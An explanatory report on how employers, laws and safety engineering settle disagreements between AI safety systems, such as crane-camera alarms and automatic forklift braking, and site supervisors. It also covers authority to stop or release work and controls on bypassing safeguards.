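# Who Prevails When an AI System and a Site Supervisor Disagree About Safety at Work

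## What AI systems do in workplace safety and how they come to disagree with supervisors

Employers use artificial intelligence (AI) for a growing range of safety tasks. Software monitors cameras and sensors for hazards, scores the risk of a job, drafts safety procedures and, in some places, slows or stops a machine. On most worksites, the site supervisor, who has day-to-day charge of a piece of work and the people doing it, already does some of these tasks. Sooner or later the two will conflict, for example when an alarm sounds and the supervisor can see no reason for it, or when the supervisor wants to halt a job that the software rates as safe.

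An employer can decide in advance whose judgement people should act on when an AI system and a supervisor disagree. A written rule that settles this is called an order of precedence, or a deference hierarchy. Researchers have rarely studied these disagreements on real worksites, so much of the relevant evidence comes from aviation, medicine and laboratory experiments, and it only partly applies to worksites.

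### What employers use

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, has catalogued examples of how industry uses AI. In *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025) explain that they ran an anonymous online survey from August to November 2024, mostly through LinkedIn, and asked HSE staff to add cases that they or their industry contacts knew about. HSE's call for examples, *Help shape the future of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and health and safety* (2024), covered trials as well as tools in regular use, so some cases may be pilots. The researchers removed 47 of the 294 entries, including duplicates, wish lists and complaints about AI in general. That left 247 cases from 14 sectors, 150 of them from the survey, in four areas of use.

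| Area of use | Share of the 247 cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Health and safety management | 25.9% | Drafting risk assessments and procedures; finding patterns in accident reports |
| Control of equipment and process plant | 21.0% | Driverless quarry vehicles; warehouse forklifts; fill-level limits on process plant |
| Occupational monitoring | 16.2% | Cameras that check protective equipment; warnings when people and vehicles come too close; fatigue monitors |
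| Maintenance systems | 3.6% | Drone inspections; prediction of equipment failure |
| Other | 33% (82 cases) | Cases that matched none of the four descriptions closely enough |

The shares are rough because software sorted the descriptions, and it got the area right in about 84% of a sample of 100 that the researchers checked. In a finer breakdown of the same cases, the most common use was writing safety documents (25.1%), followed by camera systems (10.1%) and driver monitoring (9.3%).

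A collection like this can show what exists but not how common it is, because the respondents selected themselves and nobody knows how many employers saw the survey and ignored it. It also doesn't show that the tools work. One respondent claimed that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, writes safety documents with more than 90% accuracy, but the respondent is the only source for that figure. One of the seven questions was how AI had helped improve safety and productivity, which presupposes that it had. Most importantly for this report, none of the questions covered what happens when a system and the person in charge disagree.

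The nearest recent figures on how widely employers use AI are American. Wolters Kluwer and the National Safety Council's *The Safety Shift* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,053 people, mostly safety and operations managers, in February and March 2026. Of these, 20% reported extensive use of AI in safety programmes, 62% moderate or limited use, 16% pilots and 2% none. Wolters Kluwer sells safety software, and "use" could mean anything from a site full of cameras to a chatbot that tidies up reports, so the figures are weak evidence of how many supervisors work next to a system that can contradict them. About half of respondents (51%) named overreliance on AI at the expense of human judgement as a concern. The National Safety Council's press release, *NSC, Wolters Kluwer Enablon Report Finds Adoption of AI Growing Rapidly* (2026), gives 65%, but in the full report that is the peak among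 organisations less ready for AI.

### Advice and automatic action

An AI output is any alert, score, recommendation, document or automatic action that the system produces and that is relevant to the work. Silence also counts as an output when the system could have raised an alert, because people on site will tend to take it as a sign that nothing is wrong.

Most of the tools in HSE's catalogue give advisory outputs, which have no effect until a person acts on them. In camera systems, a model marks people, helmets or vehicles in each video frame, and a rule raises an alert when, in an example from the National Law Review, somebody walks into a press area without safety glasses. Fatigue monitors look for signs of tiredness in a driver's behaviour or in data from a wearable device. Risk scores work more slowly. *Using AI to Improve Safety* (2026), a guide from the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes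 a predictive tool that keeps marking one work zone as high-risk for falls, based on past incidents, near misses and camera observations. AI-written procedures are also advisory, since they have no effect until someone adopts them. Some firms also use AI to check documents that people have written. NEBOSH's *AI*, an article from a British body that awards safety qualifications, features a contractor in Norway with long method statements and lifting plans to review.

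An automatic safeguard stops or limits equipment without waiting for a person. Chambers and colleagues list a system on refuse lorries that prevents the bin lift from operating while a worker is in the danger zone. The National Law Review describes a forklift that slows down when a pedestrian comes round a blind corner. Other systems also control the machine's ordinary operation. In Hong Kong, The Standard's *AI Crane ends gruelling high altitude work* describes a crane meant to learn from experienced operators how to keep its hook from swinging, and then to do it automatically.

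Whether a system advises or acts by itself changes which decisions are left to people. A stop decision halts work or prevents it from starting. A release decision starts, continues or restarts work after a person or system has raised a concern. When the system only advises, people make both decisions. The National Law Review recommends that people make the final decision on whether to stop or restart work. But when a forklift brakes by itself, it stops before anyone can decide, so only the release decision is left.

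A person overrides an AI system by acting against its output or cancelling an action it has taken, for example by carrying on after an alarm or restarting a machine that a safeguard has halted. Safe Work Australia's *Example opportunities and risks of AI and digital technologies* (2026), a fact sheet from the national safety policy body, warns that workers may have little authority to override such systems or may not know how. Halting a job when the system has raised no concern is usually simpler, since many employers recognise a stop-work authority, which is the power of a worker or supervisor to halt work they believe is unsafe.

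### A crane beside a walkway

On a hypothetical building site, a tower crane lifts loads beside a walkway that people use all day. A camera system covers the ground below the hook. When it detects a person under the load, it sounds an alarm on the ground and shows a warning in the operator's cab, but it can't stop the crane. A site supervisor runs the lift, talks to the operator and ground crew by radio, and decides when to lift or hold a load.

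*Learning-based safety lifting monitoring system for cranes on construction sites* (Chen, Ng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for lifting prefabricated building modules, built using data collected on two sites in Hong Kong. A camera detects people and modules, a laser scanner measures how far away they are, and software checks whether anyone is inside an upright cylinder centred on the module. If so, a light flashes, a speaker sounds, and the operator gets the warning along with live video. In tests on single images, the model found 77% of the people, and 85% of its detections of people were correct. These figures don't give the share of lifts that would go wrong, because the system may well detect in the next frame a person it missed in the last.

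Before a system can warn that people are under a load, it also has to establish that the load is in the air. *Privacy-Aware Synthetic Video Benchmarking and Relational Evaluation for Worker-Under-Suspended-Load Detection* (2026) describes a way to do this from video alone. The software uses the feet of nearby workers to estimate ground level. For each worker, it measures the gap in the picture between their feet and the underside of the load, then divides it by the worker's height. If the largest ratio passes a threshold, the software treats the load as suspended and draws a zone beneath it that widens towards the ground, with allowances for the load's height, its recent movement and the swing of the crane. Each step is an estimate, and on stepped or sloping ground a worker's feet could be a poor guide to the level of the ground under the load.

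Hong Kong now requires crane alarms on private building projects costing more than HK$30 million, according to the Hong Kong Buildings Department's *Smart Site Safety System*. The alarms don't have to use AI, but they must reach both the crane operator and anyone who enters the danger zone. A safety officer sets the zone, generally at least 7 metres around the hook. On a narrow site, a walkway may well lie inside the zone, so people will set off the alarm even when they are walking where they should. The department accepts that some sites can't meet the reference size and lets contractors adapt the zone or use other measures.

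### Four kinds of disagreement

**The system reports danger and the supervisor sees none.** An alarm may sound while the walkway looks empty. A worker may be standing behind a stack of formwork, visible to the camera but not to the supervisor. The system may also have mistaken a jacket on a railing for a person, or put a real person in the wrong place. Chen and colleagues' system misplaced people by 0.78 metres on average and modules by 1.56 metres, which is enough to put someone near the edge of the zone on the wrong side of it. Risk scores can cause the same disagreement when they are out of date. If the supervisor had guardrails put up last week, a score based on last year's falls may still mark the area as dangerous.

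**The system gives no warning, or reports that conditions are safe, and the supervisor sees danger.** A missing warning has several possible causes. The camera may have had a clear view and found nobody, or a pallet may have blocked it. Somebody may also have switched off the alarm by accident; Safe Work Australia lists system updates that disable sensors or alarms among its examples of risk. Sometimes the system has all the data it needs and still gives no warning. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) tested five language models on 60 scenarios made up of sensor readings. The models were nearly perfect when one reading had crossed its limit, but they gave no precautionary warning when several readings were raised together and each was still under its own limit. This is weak evidence about current systems, because the paper is a single-author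 preprint and the models were older ones (one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, is also very small). An experienced supervisor would still want to know about the pattern, since several slightly abnormal readings are often a reason to stop and look.

Safe Work Australia gives the example of workers and employers who rely solely on technology to detect fatigue and ignore the workers' own signs of tiredness when the system raises no alarm. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself.

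**The system and the supervisor may agree on the danger but disagree on the remedy.** Suppose a person walks under the load halfway through a lift. The camera system's display signals the operator to stop. The supervisor would rather keep the load moving for a few more seconds and set it down on clear ground, because stopping would leave it hanging over the walkway. A rule that the more cautious side prevails doesn't settle this disagreement on its own, because it isn't obvious which remedy is more cautious.

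**The AI's written procedure contradicts the supervisor's practice.** Given how much of the reported use consists of writing documents, this may be the commonest kind, though nobody has counted. University of Cambridge's *Why AI can’t write risk assessments (and why humans still matter)* describes what happened when staff asked ChatGPT to assess an experiment with a hazardous chemical. With no other context to go on, it produced a plausible document for a school science laboratory. Staff could have told it where they worked, so the test was a harsh one, but their objection was broader: the research was new, and a model would have no knowledge of it. Training slides that Michigan Tech published in August 2026 warn of drafts that are 80% correct and lack the site controls that keep people alive, and of overstretched reviewers who correct the style and leave the substance alone. (The 80% looks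 like a rule of thumb rather than a measurement.)

On the crane site, an AI-drafted lifting plan might call for a signaller at one end of the walkway when the supervisor always posts one at both. Or the plan might correctly require a barrier that the supervisor habitually leaves out. Unlike an alarm, a procedure usually leaves time to argue before the work starts. But once a manager has signed the plan, it is the company's procedure, and a supervisor who departs from it may not know that software wrote it.

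### What each side can know

Many of these disputes arise because the AI system and the supervisor have different information. The camera system runs all the time, including when the supervisor is on the radio or looking at the hook. It may also have the better view. *Crane Lowering Guidance Using a Attachable Camera Module for Driver Vision Support* (2026) notes that a suspended load creates blind spots and can hide its own landing point, and proposes attaching a camera to the load. Other sensors detect things no person could, such as a change in a motor's vibration that has preceded past failures.

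The supervisor knows what has changed since this morning, for example that the wind has picked up, that today's load is an awkward shape the crew has never lifted, or that a delivery driver has just asked to cut across the walkway. A rigger may radio the supervisor that a sling looks frayed, which no camera on the site will pick up. Much of this never reaches a computer. Software also can't take account of a permit to work, the document that authorises a particular risky job on a particular day, if the permit exists only on paper. In the Wolters Kluwer and National Safety Council survey, 50% of respondents had digitalised their hazard identification and risk assessments, but only 30% had digitalised their permits to work.

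Supervisors also tend to know little about what an AI system misses, and the system tends to have little information about what supervisors miss. In HSE's collection, the type of AI was given as "don't know" for 23.5% of camera systems. A supervisor who doesn't know what a system was built to detect will find it hard to judge whether to trust an alarm or the lack of one. This makes it difficult to achieve appropriate reliance, which means following an AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

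### Missed hazards and needless stops

Disagreements can end badly in two ways. One is a missed hazard, a real danger that did not lead to a stop. On the crane site, this means the lift goes on while somebody is under the load. The other is a needless stop, made when there was no danger, as when the crew waits with the load hanging because of a jacket on a railing.

Both terms describe what happened on the site, regardless of whether the camera was right. If the alarm correctly sounds and the supervisor waves the lift through, that is a missed hazard, even though the system worked. If the alarm sounds for no reason and the supervisor glances at the walkway and carries on, no needless stop has occurred. A more accurate camera therefore does not by itself make a site safer, because safety also depends a good deal on what people do with the camera's output. An order of precedence can change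 what they do.

A needless stop is also easier to notice than a missed hazard, because the crane stands idle and someone has to explain the delay. A missed hazard usually goes unnoticed, since most loads don't fall and the person underneath may never learn that they were in danger. An employer who judges a system by complaints and injuries will therefore probably hear too much about needless stops and too little about missed hazards.

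An employer can reduce missed hazards by accepting more needless stops, but only up to a point. A wider danger zone catches people earlier and halts more lifts unnecessarily. However, respondents to HSE's survey also reported alert fatigue, in which frequent warnings dull people's attention until they ignore the ones that matter. If the alarm sounds for everyone who uses the walkway, the operator may soon stop looking up when it does.

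## Who has authority over safety decisions in law

The law has already given some safety decisions to particular people before an employer writes an order of precedence. In the United States, for example, a crane operator can refuse to lift a load, and the site supervisor can't simply order the lift to go ahead. But the law in the United States, Britain, Australia and the European Union offers little guidance on the dispute in the crane example, where a camera system reports danger and the supervisor sees none. Many of the relevant rules are older than these systems, and the newer ones deal mainly with how companies design and manage AI.

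As worded, these laws stop short of requiring the human to prevail over the machine, which leaves the employer with several decisions to make.

### Duty, power, competence and answerability

Authority over safety covers four things: the legal duty to keep people safe, the power to stop or release the work, the competence to judge whether it is safe, and the responsibility to answer for the decision afterwards to a manager, an inspector or a court. On a small job, one person may have all four.

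On the crane site, the duty to keep people safe, the knowledge to judge a hazard, the authority to decide and the accountability for an accident are divided among different people. The contractor has the duty as employer, but its directors are in an office and can't tell whether the walkway is clear. The rigger who spots a frayed sling is probably the best judge of that sling, yet may have no say in whether the lift resumes once the crew has replaced it. The operator can refuse a load without being responsible for where the walkway runs. The supervisor may have to answer for an accident even though a project manager chose the camera system, set its danger zone and fixed the day's schedule.

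An AI system can have some of these things too. If the contractor connected the camera system to the hoist, it would have the power to stop a lift. It may also detect people better than a busy supervisor does, which is a narrow kind of competence. But it can't have a legal duty, and no court can punish it. When an employer lets software decide, people therefore still hold the duty and answer for the decision, including some who may have had no part in it.

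### The United States: anyone can stop a lift, few can release it

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates workplace safety at federal level, and its construction rules make the employer responsible for safety. According to the North Carolina Department of Labor, the basic requirements are that the employer set up and maintain the necessary safety programmes, have "competent persons" inspect the site and equipment regularly, and let only people with suitable training or experience operate machinery. A contractor therefore can't pass this responsibility to the vendor of a camera system, whatever the sales contract promises about accuracy.

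Under these rules, a competent person is someone who can recognise hazards and whom the employer has authorised to correct them promptly. A site supervisor is often the obvious choice, but the employer still has to designate them. OSHA's *Operation*, the federal standard on operating cranes, leaves several decisions to the competent person. After a local storm warning, they must determine whether to secure the crane as the manufacturer recommends. They must also adjust the equipment or the work for wind, ice and snow. A forecasting tool could inform these decisions, but the standard requires a person to make them.

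Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Authority to stop operation* (2011), the crane operator has a separate power to stop work and refuse loads whenever there is a safety concern, until a qualified person finds that the work is safe. FindLaw's *Authority to stop operation* (2025), current as of January 2025, has the same wording. OSHA's explanation of the rule, which the compliance publisher J. J. Keller reproduces, refers to the definition of a qualified person. One way to qualify is through a recognised degree, certificate or professional standing.

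Suppose the camera alarm sounds, and the operator stops because the load hides part of the walkway. The supervisor looks, sees nobody and tells the operator to carry on. The operator can keep refusing unless the supervisor is a qualified person. The operator can also keep refusing if the camera display switches back to green, because the rule requires a person to determine that it is safe to continue.

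The crane standard also requires anyone who becomes aware of a safety problem to alert the operator or the signal person by giving a stop signal, which the operator must obey. If somebody walks under the load and a rigger signals a stop, the operator has to stop, even if the supervisor would rather keep the load moving and set it down on clear ground. It isn't clear that the operator must also obey a stop message from the camera system on a display in the cab, because "anyone" most naturally means a person.

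The provision most relevant to AI is probably OSHA's ban on using safety devices and operational aids as a substitute for the operator's professional judgement. The standard dates from 2010 and doesn't mention AI, but an alarm that warns the operator about people under a load looks very much like an operational aid.

This rule forbids letting the device replace the operator's judgement, but it doesn't give that judgement priority over the alarm. An operator who lifts without looking because the camera system has raised no alarm breaks the rule. An operator who hears the alarm, checks the walkway and decides to continue has used their own judgement, and the rule doesn't settle whether they were right to continue. The rule is therefore most useful against automation bias when a system is silent, and much less useful when the system reports danger.

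Elsewhere in the same standard, an instrument's reading can stop a person from proceeding. The operator may check a load's weight by beginning to hoist it and reading a device such as a load indicator. If the reading shows that the load exceeds 75% of the crane's maximum rated capacity at the longest radius of the lift, the operator must not proceed, however confident they are, until they have verified the weight by another method, such as the manufacturer's figure or a recognised calculation.

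The standard has a similar rule for a device that fails. If the crane's rated capacities are available in the cab only in electronic form and a failure makes them inaccessible, the operator must stop work immediately or follow safe shutdown procedures.

Employers must follow the crane manufacturer's operating procedures. Where these are unavailable, a qualified person must develop the procedures for the operational controls, and a registered professional engineer must develop and sign those that concern the crane's capacity. Software could presumably help draft these procedures, but a chatbot's draft alone would not meet the requirement.

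These rules are unusually detailed because cranes are unusually dangerous. An employer that runs forklifts in a warehouse can't assume that the law divides authority the same way there.

### Britain and Australia: general duties

In Britain, HSE considers that existing health and safety law applies to AI. An employer's duty to control risk therefore covers a camera system as it does other equipment. This duty makes the employer responsible for how people use the system, but does not establish whether the supervisor or the alarm should prevail when they disagree.

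Australia takes a similar approach in its model work health and safety laws, which most states and territories have adopted in some form. The main duty falls on a "person conducting a business or undertaking", which includes employers. According to Safe Work Australia, such a business must identify how the AI it uses could affect health and safety, and eliminate or minimise the risks so far as is reasonably practicable. It must also train workers to use the technology safely and consult them before introducing it. That consultation seems a natural place to discuss the order of precedence, since it determines what workers have to do when an alarm sounds.

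On many sites, more than one business has duties for the same lift. The operator may work for a crane hire company, the supervisor for the main contractor and the rigger for a subcontractor. The model laws require these businesses to consult and coordinate with one another. If the hire company tells its operators to stop at every alarm and the contractor tells its supervisors to use their discretion, their instructions conflict, which they could have discovered in advance by consulting each other. Designers of AI also have duties, including giving the businesses that use their products adequate information about hazards. A supplier that tells a contractor where its cameras perform badly has met part of its duty, but the contractor still has to act on the information.

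The model laws also give workers a right to cease unsafe work. This form of stop-work authority helps most when a worker sees a danger that the system doesn't detect, but it doesn't determine who may restart the work.

New South Wales has gone further than the model laws with a 2026 Act on digital work systems. SafeWork NSW, the state regulator, explains in *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)* that a "digital work system" means an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or an online platform. The Act makes explicit that a business's existing duty of care includes ensuring, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its use of these systems doesn't put workers at risk. It adds a duty about systems that allocate work. It also lets union officials who hold an entry permit and suspect a breach require reasonable assistance to inspect a system,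 after giving between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice.

None of this establishes who prevails in a disagreement. The duty about allocating work comes closest, but it is aimed at different problems. In the version of the bill that the lower house passed, which is the text of NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026), the risks to consider were excessive workloads, excessive performance metrics, excessive surveillance and unlawful discrimination. The Act's supporters were more concerned with who answers for an algorithm's effects. Mondaq's *NSW regulates WHS risks arising from digital work systems* quotes the minister, Sophie Cotsis, as stating that if a business delegates tasks to an algorithm that creates harm, "managers are responsible for the human impact". (The question of liability after an accident comes up again later, in connection with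 sites that have no written rule.)

Most of the Act was not yet in force by mid-2026. It received assent on 18 February, but only the provisions connected with preparing guidelines on the union inspection power took effect. The rest can't take effect until at least one month after the regulator publishes those guidelines. In June, SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* set out two rounds of targeted consultation and a public consultation of four to six weeks, all to be held before the guidelines are finalised.

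Changes to the national model laws are further off. In November 2026, Safe Work Australia released a review of these laws with 21 recommendations, including a national strategy on AI hazards. A recommendation takes effect only if ministers agree and each state and territory then changes its own law (Hall & Wilcox, *Model WHS Laws Best Practice Review Has Landed*, 2026).

### The European Union: a power to disregard the output

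The EU's AI Act has the most explicit wording on overriding an AI system. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that carries extra requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, must supply it in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and to bring the system to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. All of these requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

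Article 26 covers the deployer, which is usually the employer here. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, the deployer must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The American rule on competent persons similarly requires the same person to have both competence and authority. "Support" is vague. It might include backing a supervisor who ignores a false alarm and loses the company an hour arguing about it, but Article 14 has no rule against punishing an overseer for using the power to override.

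Deployers must also suspend an AI system and inform the provider and the authorities if its use may put health and safety at risk, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*. If the crane's camera system kept missing people in dark clothing, the contractor might have to stop using it. That would not settle whether the crane could keep lifting without it.

#### Which workplace systems the rules cover

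Articles 14 and 26 matter to an employer only if its system is high-risk, and many workplace safety tools may not be. A system can be high-risk in two ways. First, its use may be listed in Annex III to the Act, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* summarises as including employment and critical infrastructure. Software that monitors workers and rates their behaviour could well fall under employment. Second, the system may be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body.

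In July 2026 the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed both the definition of a safety component and the timetable. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used solely for purposes unrelated to safety, such as convenience or performance optimisation, doesn't count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A camera system sold to warn of people under a load clearly has a safety purpose, but whether it is a component of the crane is less clear. It probably is if the manufacturer builds it into the crane, but it may not be if a contractor bolts it to a nearby mast with no connection to the controls.

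The Omnibus also moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act, so most of the Act, including Articles 14 and 26, no longer applies directly to AI that is high-risk because of its role in a machine. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the text requiring these additions to reflect the part of the AI Act that contains Article 14, along with four other articles. Article 26 isn't among them. Manufacturers will therefore probably have to build in a way for people to override the system, but the Omnibus doesn't require the new machinery rules to include the employer's duty to appoint overseers with competence and authority. The exact requirements will depend on what the Commission adopts.

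| System on the crane site | Likely position under EU law | Date the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Software that monitors workers and rates their behaviour | High-risk under Annex III; Articles 14 and 26 apply | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety component built into the crane | Machinery Regulation, with new requirements that reflect Article 14 | By 2 August 2028 |
| Separate camera system that only sounds an alarm | Uncertain; depends on whether it counts as part of a regulated product | 2 August 2028 at the latest, if covered |
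| Chatbot that drafts lifting plans | Probably not high-risk | None under Articles 14 and 26 |

The last row matters because writing safety documents was the most common use of AI in HSE's collection of cases. EU employers will probably find no rule in either article on who prevails when a supervisor disagrees with an AI's draft of such a document.

Even systems in the high-risk category may escape the new obligations for a while. The European Union explains in the Omnibus that if a provider lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant cut-off date, it can keep selling further units without additional obligations as long as the design doesn't change significantly. An employer could therefore buy a new camera system after the rules begin and still get one that nobody designed to meet Article 14. (A separate duty to support staff's AI literacy applies to a wider range of systems.)

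#### App-based work

The EU also has a Platform Work Directive for people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* describes rights to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect working conditions. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) includes human oversight among the requirements for platforms.

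Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. In *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), the Hungarian news site 444 names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into effect. The directive could matter when, for instance, an app sends a rider out in a storm, but it does not help a crane supervisor employed directly by a contractor.

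### Whether the human has to prevail

Article 14 offers the best support for the view that the human must prevail, since it requires that a person be able to disregard the system's output. But the person may be wrong to disregard it. If the camera correctly detects somebody behind a stack of formwork and the supervisor waves the lift through, the supervisor has used the power that Article 14 describes and missed a hazard. Under the article, providers must help overseers stay aware of the risk of relying too much on the system. It doesn't mention the opposite mistake of rejecting a correct warning, although the need to interpret outputs correctly arguably covers it.

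The stop button is also limited, because it interrupts the AI system but not necessarily the work. On the crane site, switching off the camera system would silence the alarm and leave the load moving. If the system controlled the hoist, the button might hold the load still, but Article 14 has no rule on who may move it again or what they should check first.

The person who oversees the AI system doesn't have to be the site supervisor, because Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A contractor could give the job to a safety officer, or to an analyst in a control room 50 miles away, and tell supervisors to obey every alarm unless the overseer clears it. Supervisors then couldn't overrule the system themselves, but the arrangement would probably still satisfy Article 26, provided that the overseer had real authority and enough competence to use it.

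The American crane rules, by contrast, mostly favour stopping over continuing, whoever or whatever raises the concern. Anyone can signal a stop, an instrument reading can hold up a lift, and only a qualified person can overrule an operator's refusal. A contractor's order of precedence therefore couldn't let a supervisor who isn't a qualified person overrule an operator who refuses a load, or treat the absence of an alarm as permission to lift. But the rules don't seem to prevent it from requiring a stop at every alarm, as long as the operator can bring the load to rest safely.

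The hardest case for all of these laws is the release decision when only the AI system has raised a concern. Suppose the alarm sounds, the operator pauses as the company's procedure requires, and both the operator and the supervisor think the alarm is false. The operator isn't refusing the load, so the American rule about a qualified person may not apply. The alarm is arguably a safety concern in itself, since the rule doesn't specify whose concern counts, but the rule gives the operator authority to stop without requiring them to use it. The British and Australian duties require the employer to control the risk but don't name anyone to make the decision. Article 14 would let a suitable overseer disregard the alarm, if the system were covered.

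The employer therefore has to choose who can release the lift and what they must check first. It might require the supervisor to walk over and look behind the formwork, or it might accept a glance from across the site. Either could be lawful in a particular case, but the employer would have to show that its choice adequately controlled the risk. A glance would be hard to defend if the supervisor lacked the camera's view of the walkway.

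## Disregarding advice and switching off a safeguard

A company rule that supervisors "may override the system" probably gives them more power than its author intended, because it allows them to switch off the camera system's alarm as well as to release a lift after the alarm sounds. A supervisor who hears the alarm, checks the walkway and releases the lift has overridden the system once. If the supervisor instead switches the alarm off for the afternoon, the override applies to every lift until somebody switches it back on, including lifts that another supervisor runs.

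### Three acts with different consequences

People can override an AI system by not following its advice, by cancelling one automatic action, or by disabling a function or changing its threshold.

Disregarding advice leaves the system unchanged, so the next alarm still sounds. A supervisor can reasonably make this decision alone, as long as they first make whatever check the employer has specified. Stopping a lift that the software rates as safe is also an override, but nobody should need permission for it, because the likely result is a needless stop.

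Cancelling an automatic action also affects a single event, but it sets a machine in motion again, possibly towards whatever made it stop. When a forklift brakes automatically at a blind corner, the driver may not be able to see the area the sensor covers, so the employer may want someone with a clear view to confirm that nobody is there before the driver moves off. The safeguard should also be active again as soon as the forklift moves. If the cancel button disables it for the next five minutes, pressing the button switches off the safeguard for that time instead of cancelling a single action.

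Disabling a function or changing its threshold affects every later decision. People can easily overlook that this is an override, because there may be no output to overrule at the time. Detection software typically gives each detection a score, and the alarm sounds only if the score passes a set value. If a supervisor raises that value, jackets on railings may stop triggering the alarm, but so may some people half hidden behind formwork. On a site with 60 lifts a day, a change made on Monday morning applies to 300 lifts by Friday evening. Shrinking the danger zone or lengthening the delay before an alarm works the same way. Someone who isn't trying to finish the current lift should approve such changes in writing.

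### How process industries switch safeguards off

Operators of chemical plants and offshore platforms sometimes have good reason to switch off a safeguard. A technician can't easily test a pressure sensor if every test reading shuts down the plant, so engineers bypass the sensor, and its readings temporarily have no effect. The bypass may stay in place after the test, or the next shift may not know about it. Bypass management is the set of controls meant to prevent these problems.

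BFPA's *Bypassing Safety Controls* (2024), a short rule from a British trade association for hydraulic and pneumatic equipment, requires workers to get authorisation before they disable or override safety equipment, depart from procedures or cross a barrier. It covers alarms, interlocks and monitoring equipment meant to prevent a fatality or other major accident. A camera that detects people under a crane load seems to qualify, but one that checks for gloves might not.

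The plant also needs substitute protection while a safeguard is off. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil), which regulates safety in Norway's offshore petroleum industry, requires companies to decide in advance what they will do if a safety system is bypassed, disconnected or otherwise impaired, and to do it as quickly as possible when that happens. According to Havtil's *§ 26 Safety systems*, these measures, such as limiting activity or shutting down completely, must reduce risk in proportion to the protection lost. Because the rule covers any impairment, it would apply to a sensor that somebody has blocked by accident as well as to one a manager has approved for bypass.

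The international standard IEC 61511 covers automatic safety systems in process plants. According to the trade website InstrumentationTools, it requires operators to have information on what to do before and during a bypass, how long it may last, and what to do before removing it. The plant also keeps a record of bypasses. Havtil requires the relevant personnel to know the status of every safety system at all times, and the status of active systems must be available in the central control room.

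A worksite could adapt these steps roughly as follows.

| Step | Camera system that only sounds an alarm | Proximity system that stops a truck |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | For switching it off or changing a threshold, but not for each false alarm | For switching it off; one restart needs only a check |
| Time limit | End of the lift or the shift | End of the shift at the latest |
| Substitute protection | A spotter below the hook, or a closed walkway | Nobody on foot in the truck's area, or a parked truck |
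| Record | A notice in the cab and an entry in the handover log | The same, plus a warning that people on foot can see |
| Restoration | Someone walks through the zone with no load overhead | A test with a dummy while the truck is under controlled conditions |

Requiring the crew to ask for authorisation at every false alarm would be a mistake. If the alarm sounds 40 times a day, whoever answers would probably start approving the requests without checking them.

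An AI safeguard is harder to restore than a pressure sensor because its accuracy is harder to check. A technician can apply a known pressure to the sensor and compare the reading, but a camera that detects one person in a bright jacket at noon may still miss someone in dark clothing at dusk. Walking through the zone shows that the system is on and the alarm works, but gives little indication of how often the system misses people.

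### AI as a barrier

In Norwegian offshore regulation, a barrier is a measure that prevents an accident or limits the harm. AI can be a barrier, and *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, by Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025) of the oil company Equinor, gives the example of an application that shuts down equipment as an accident develops. But AI can also cause the unsafe condition that a barrier has to deal with, and Havtil commissioned the consultancy DNV to study this. *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024) lists manual override among the possible barriers, along with control functions that don't depend on the AI, safety functions that shut the process down, and restrictions such as keeping people out of the area.

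Markussen and colleagues point out that a manual override isn't an independent barrier if its software runs on the same hardware as the AI. Suppose a camera system can stop a hoist, and the operator can overrule it only with a button on the camera system's own screen. If the computer freezes, the operator loses both the safeguard and the means of overruling it.

An AI system may raise no alarm in a situation it wasn't trained for, so a person also has to be able to detect the problem from other information, and quickly enough to act. A supervisor who watches the lift through the camera system's display has little to compare the display with. Havtil's *AI on the fast track*, the regulator's summary of the DNV study, concludes that people need ways to detect unsafe conditions that are independent of the system containing the AI.

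An independent safety function avoids some of these problems. It has its own sensors and can override the functions that run the process, so it shuts the process down when a measurement passes a limit, whatever the AI is doing. A device that stops a crane from lifting too much weight works similarly. Detecting whether someone is standing under the hook is much harder than measuring weight, so the contractor may do better with a restriction, such as closing the walkway during lifts. A wrong decision about an alarm is then much less likely to hurt anyone.

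Safety engineers give people little credit as barriers. According to Markussen and colleagues, a company must assume that a control function will develop a dangerous undetected fault more than once every ten years, unless the function meets the strict development requirements of a safety integrity level or similar. A barrier that a person must activate can reduce the risk by a factor of 10 at most, which assumes that the person fails at least one time in ten. With no other barrier, the company therefore can't claim fewer than one uncaught fault per machine every hundred years. If it has 50 such machines, it must expect at least one every two years.

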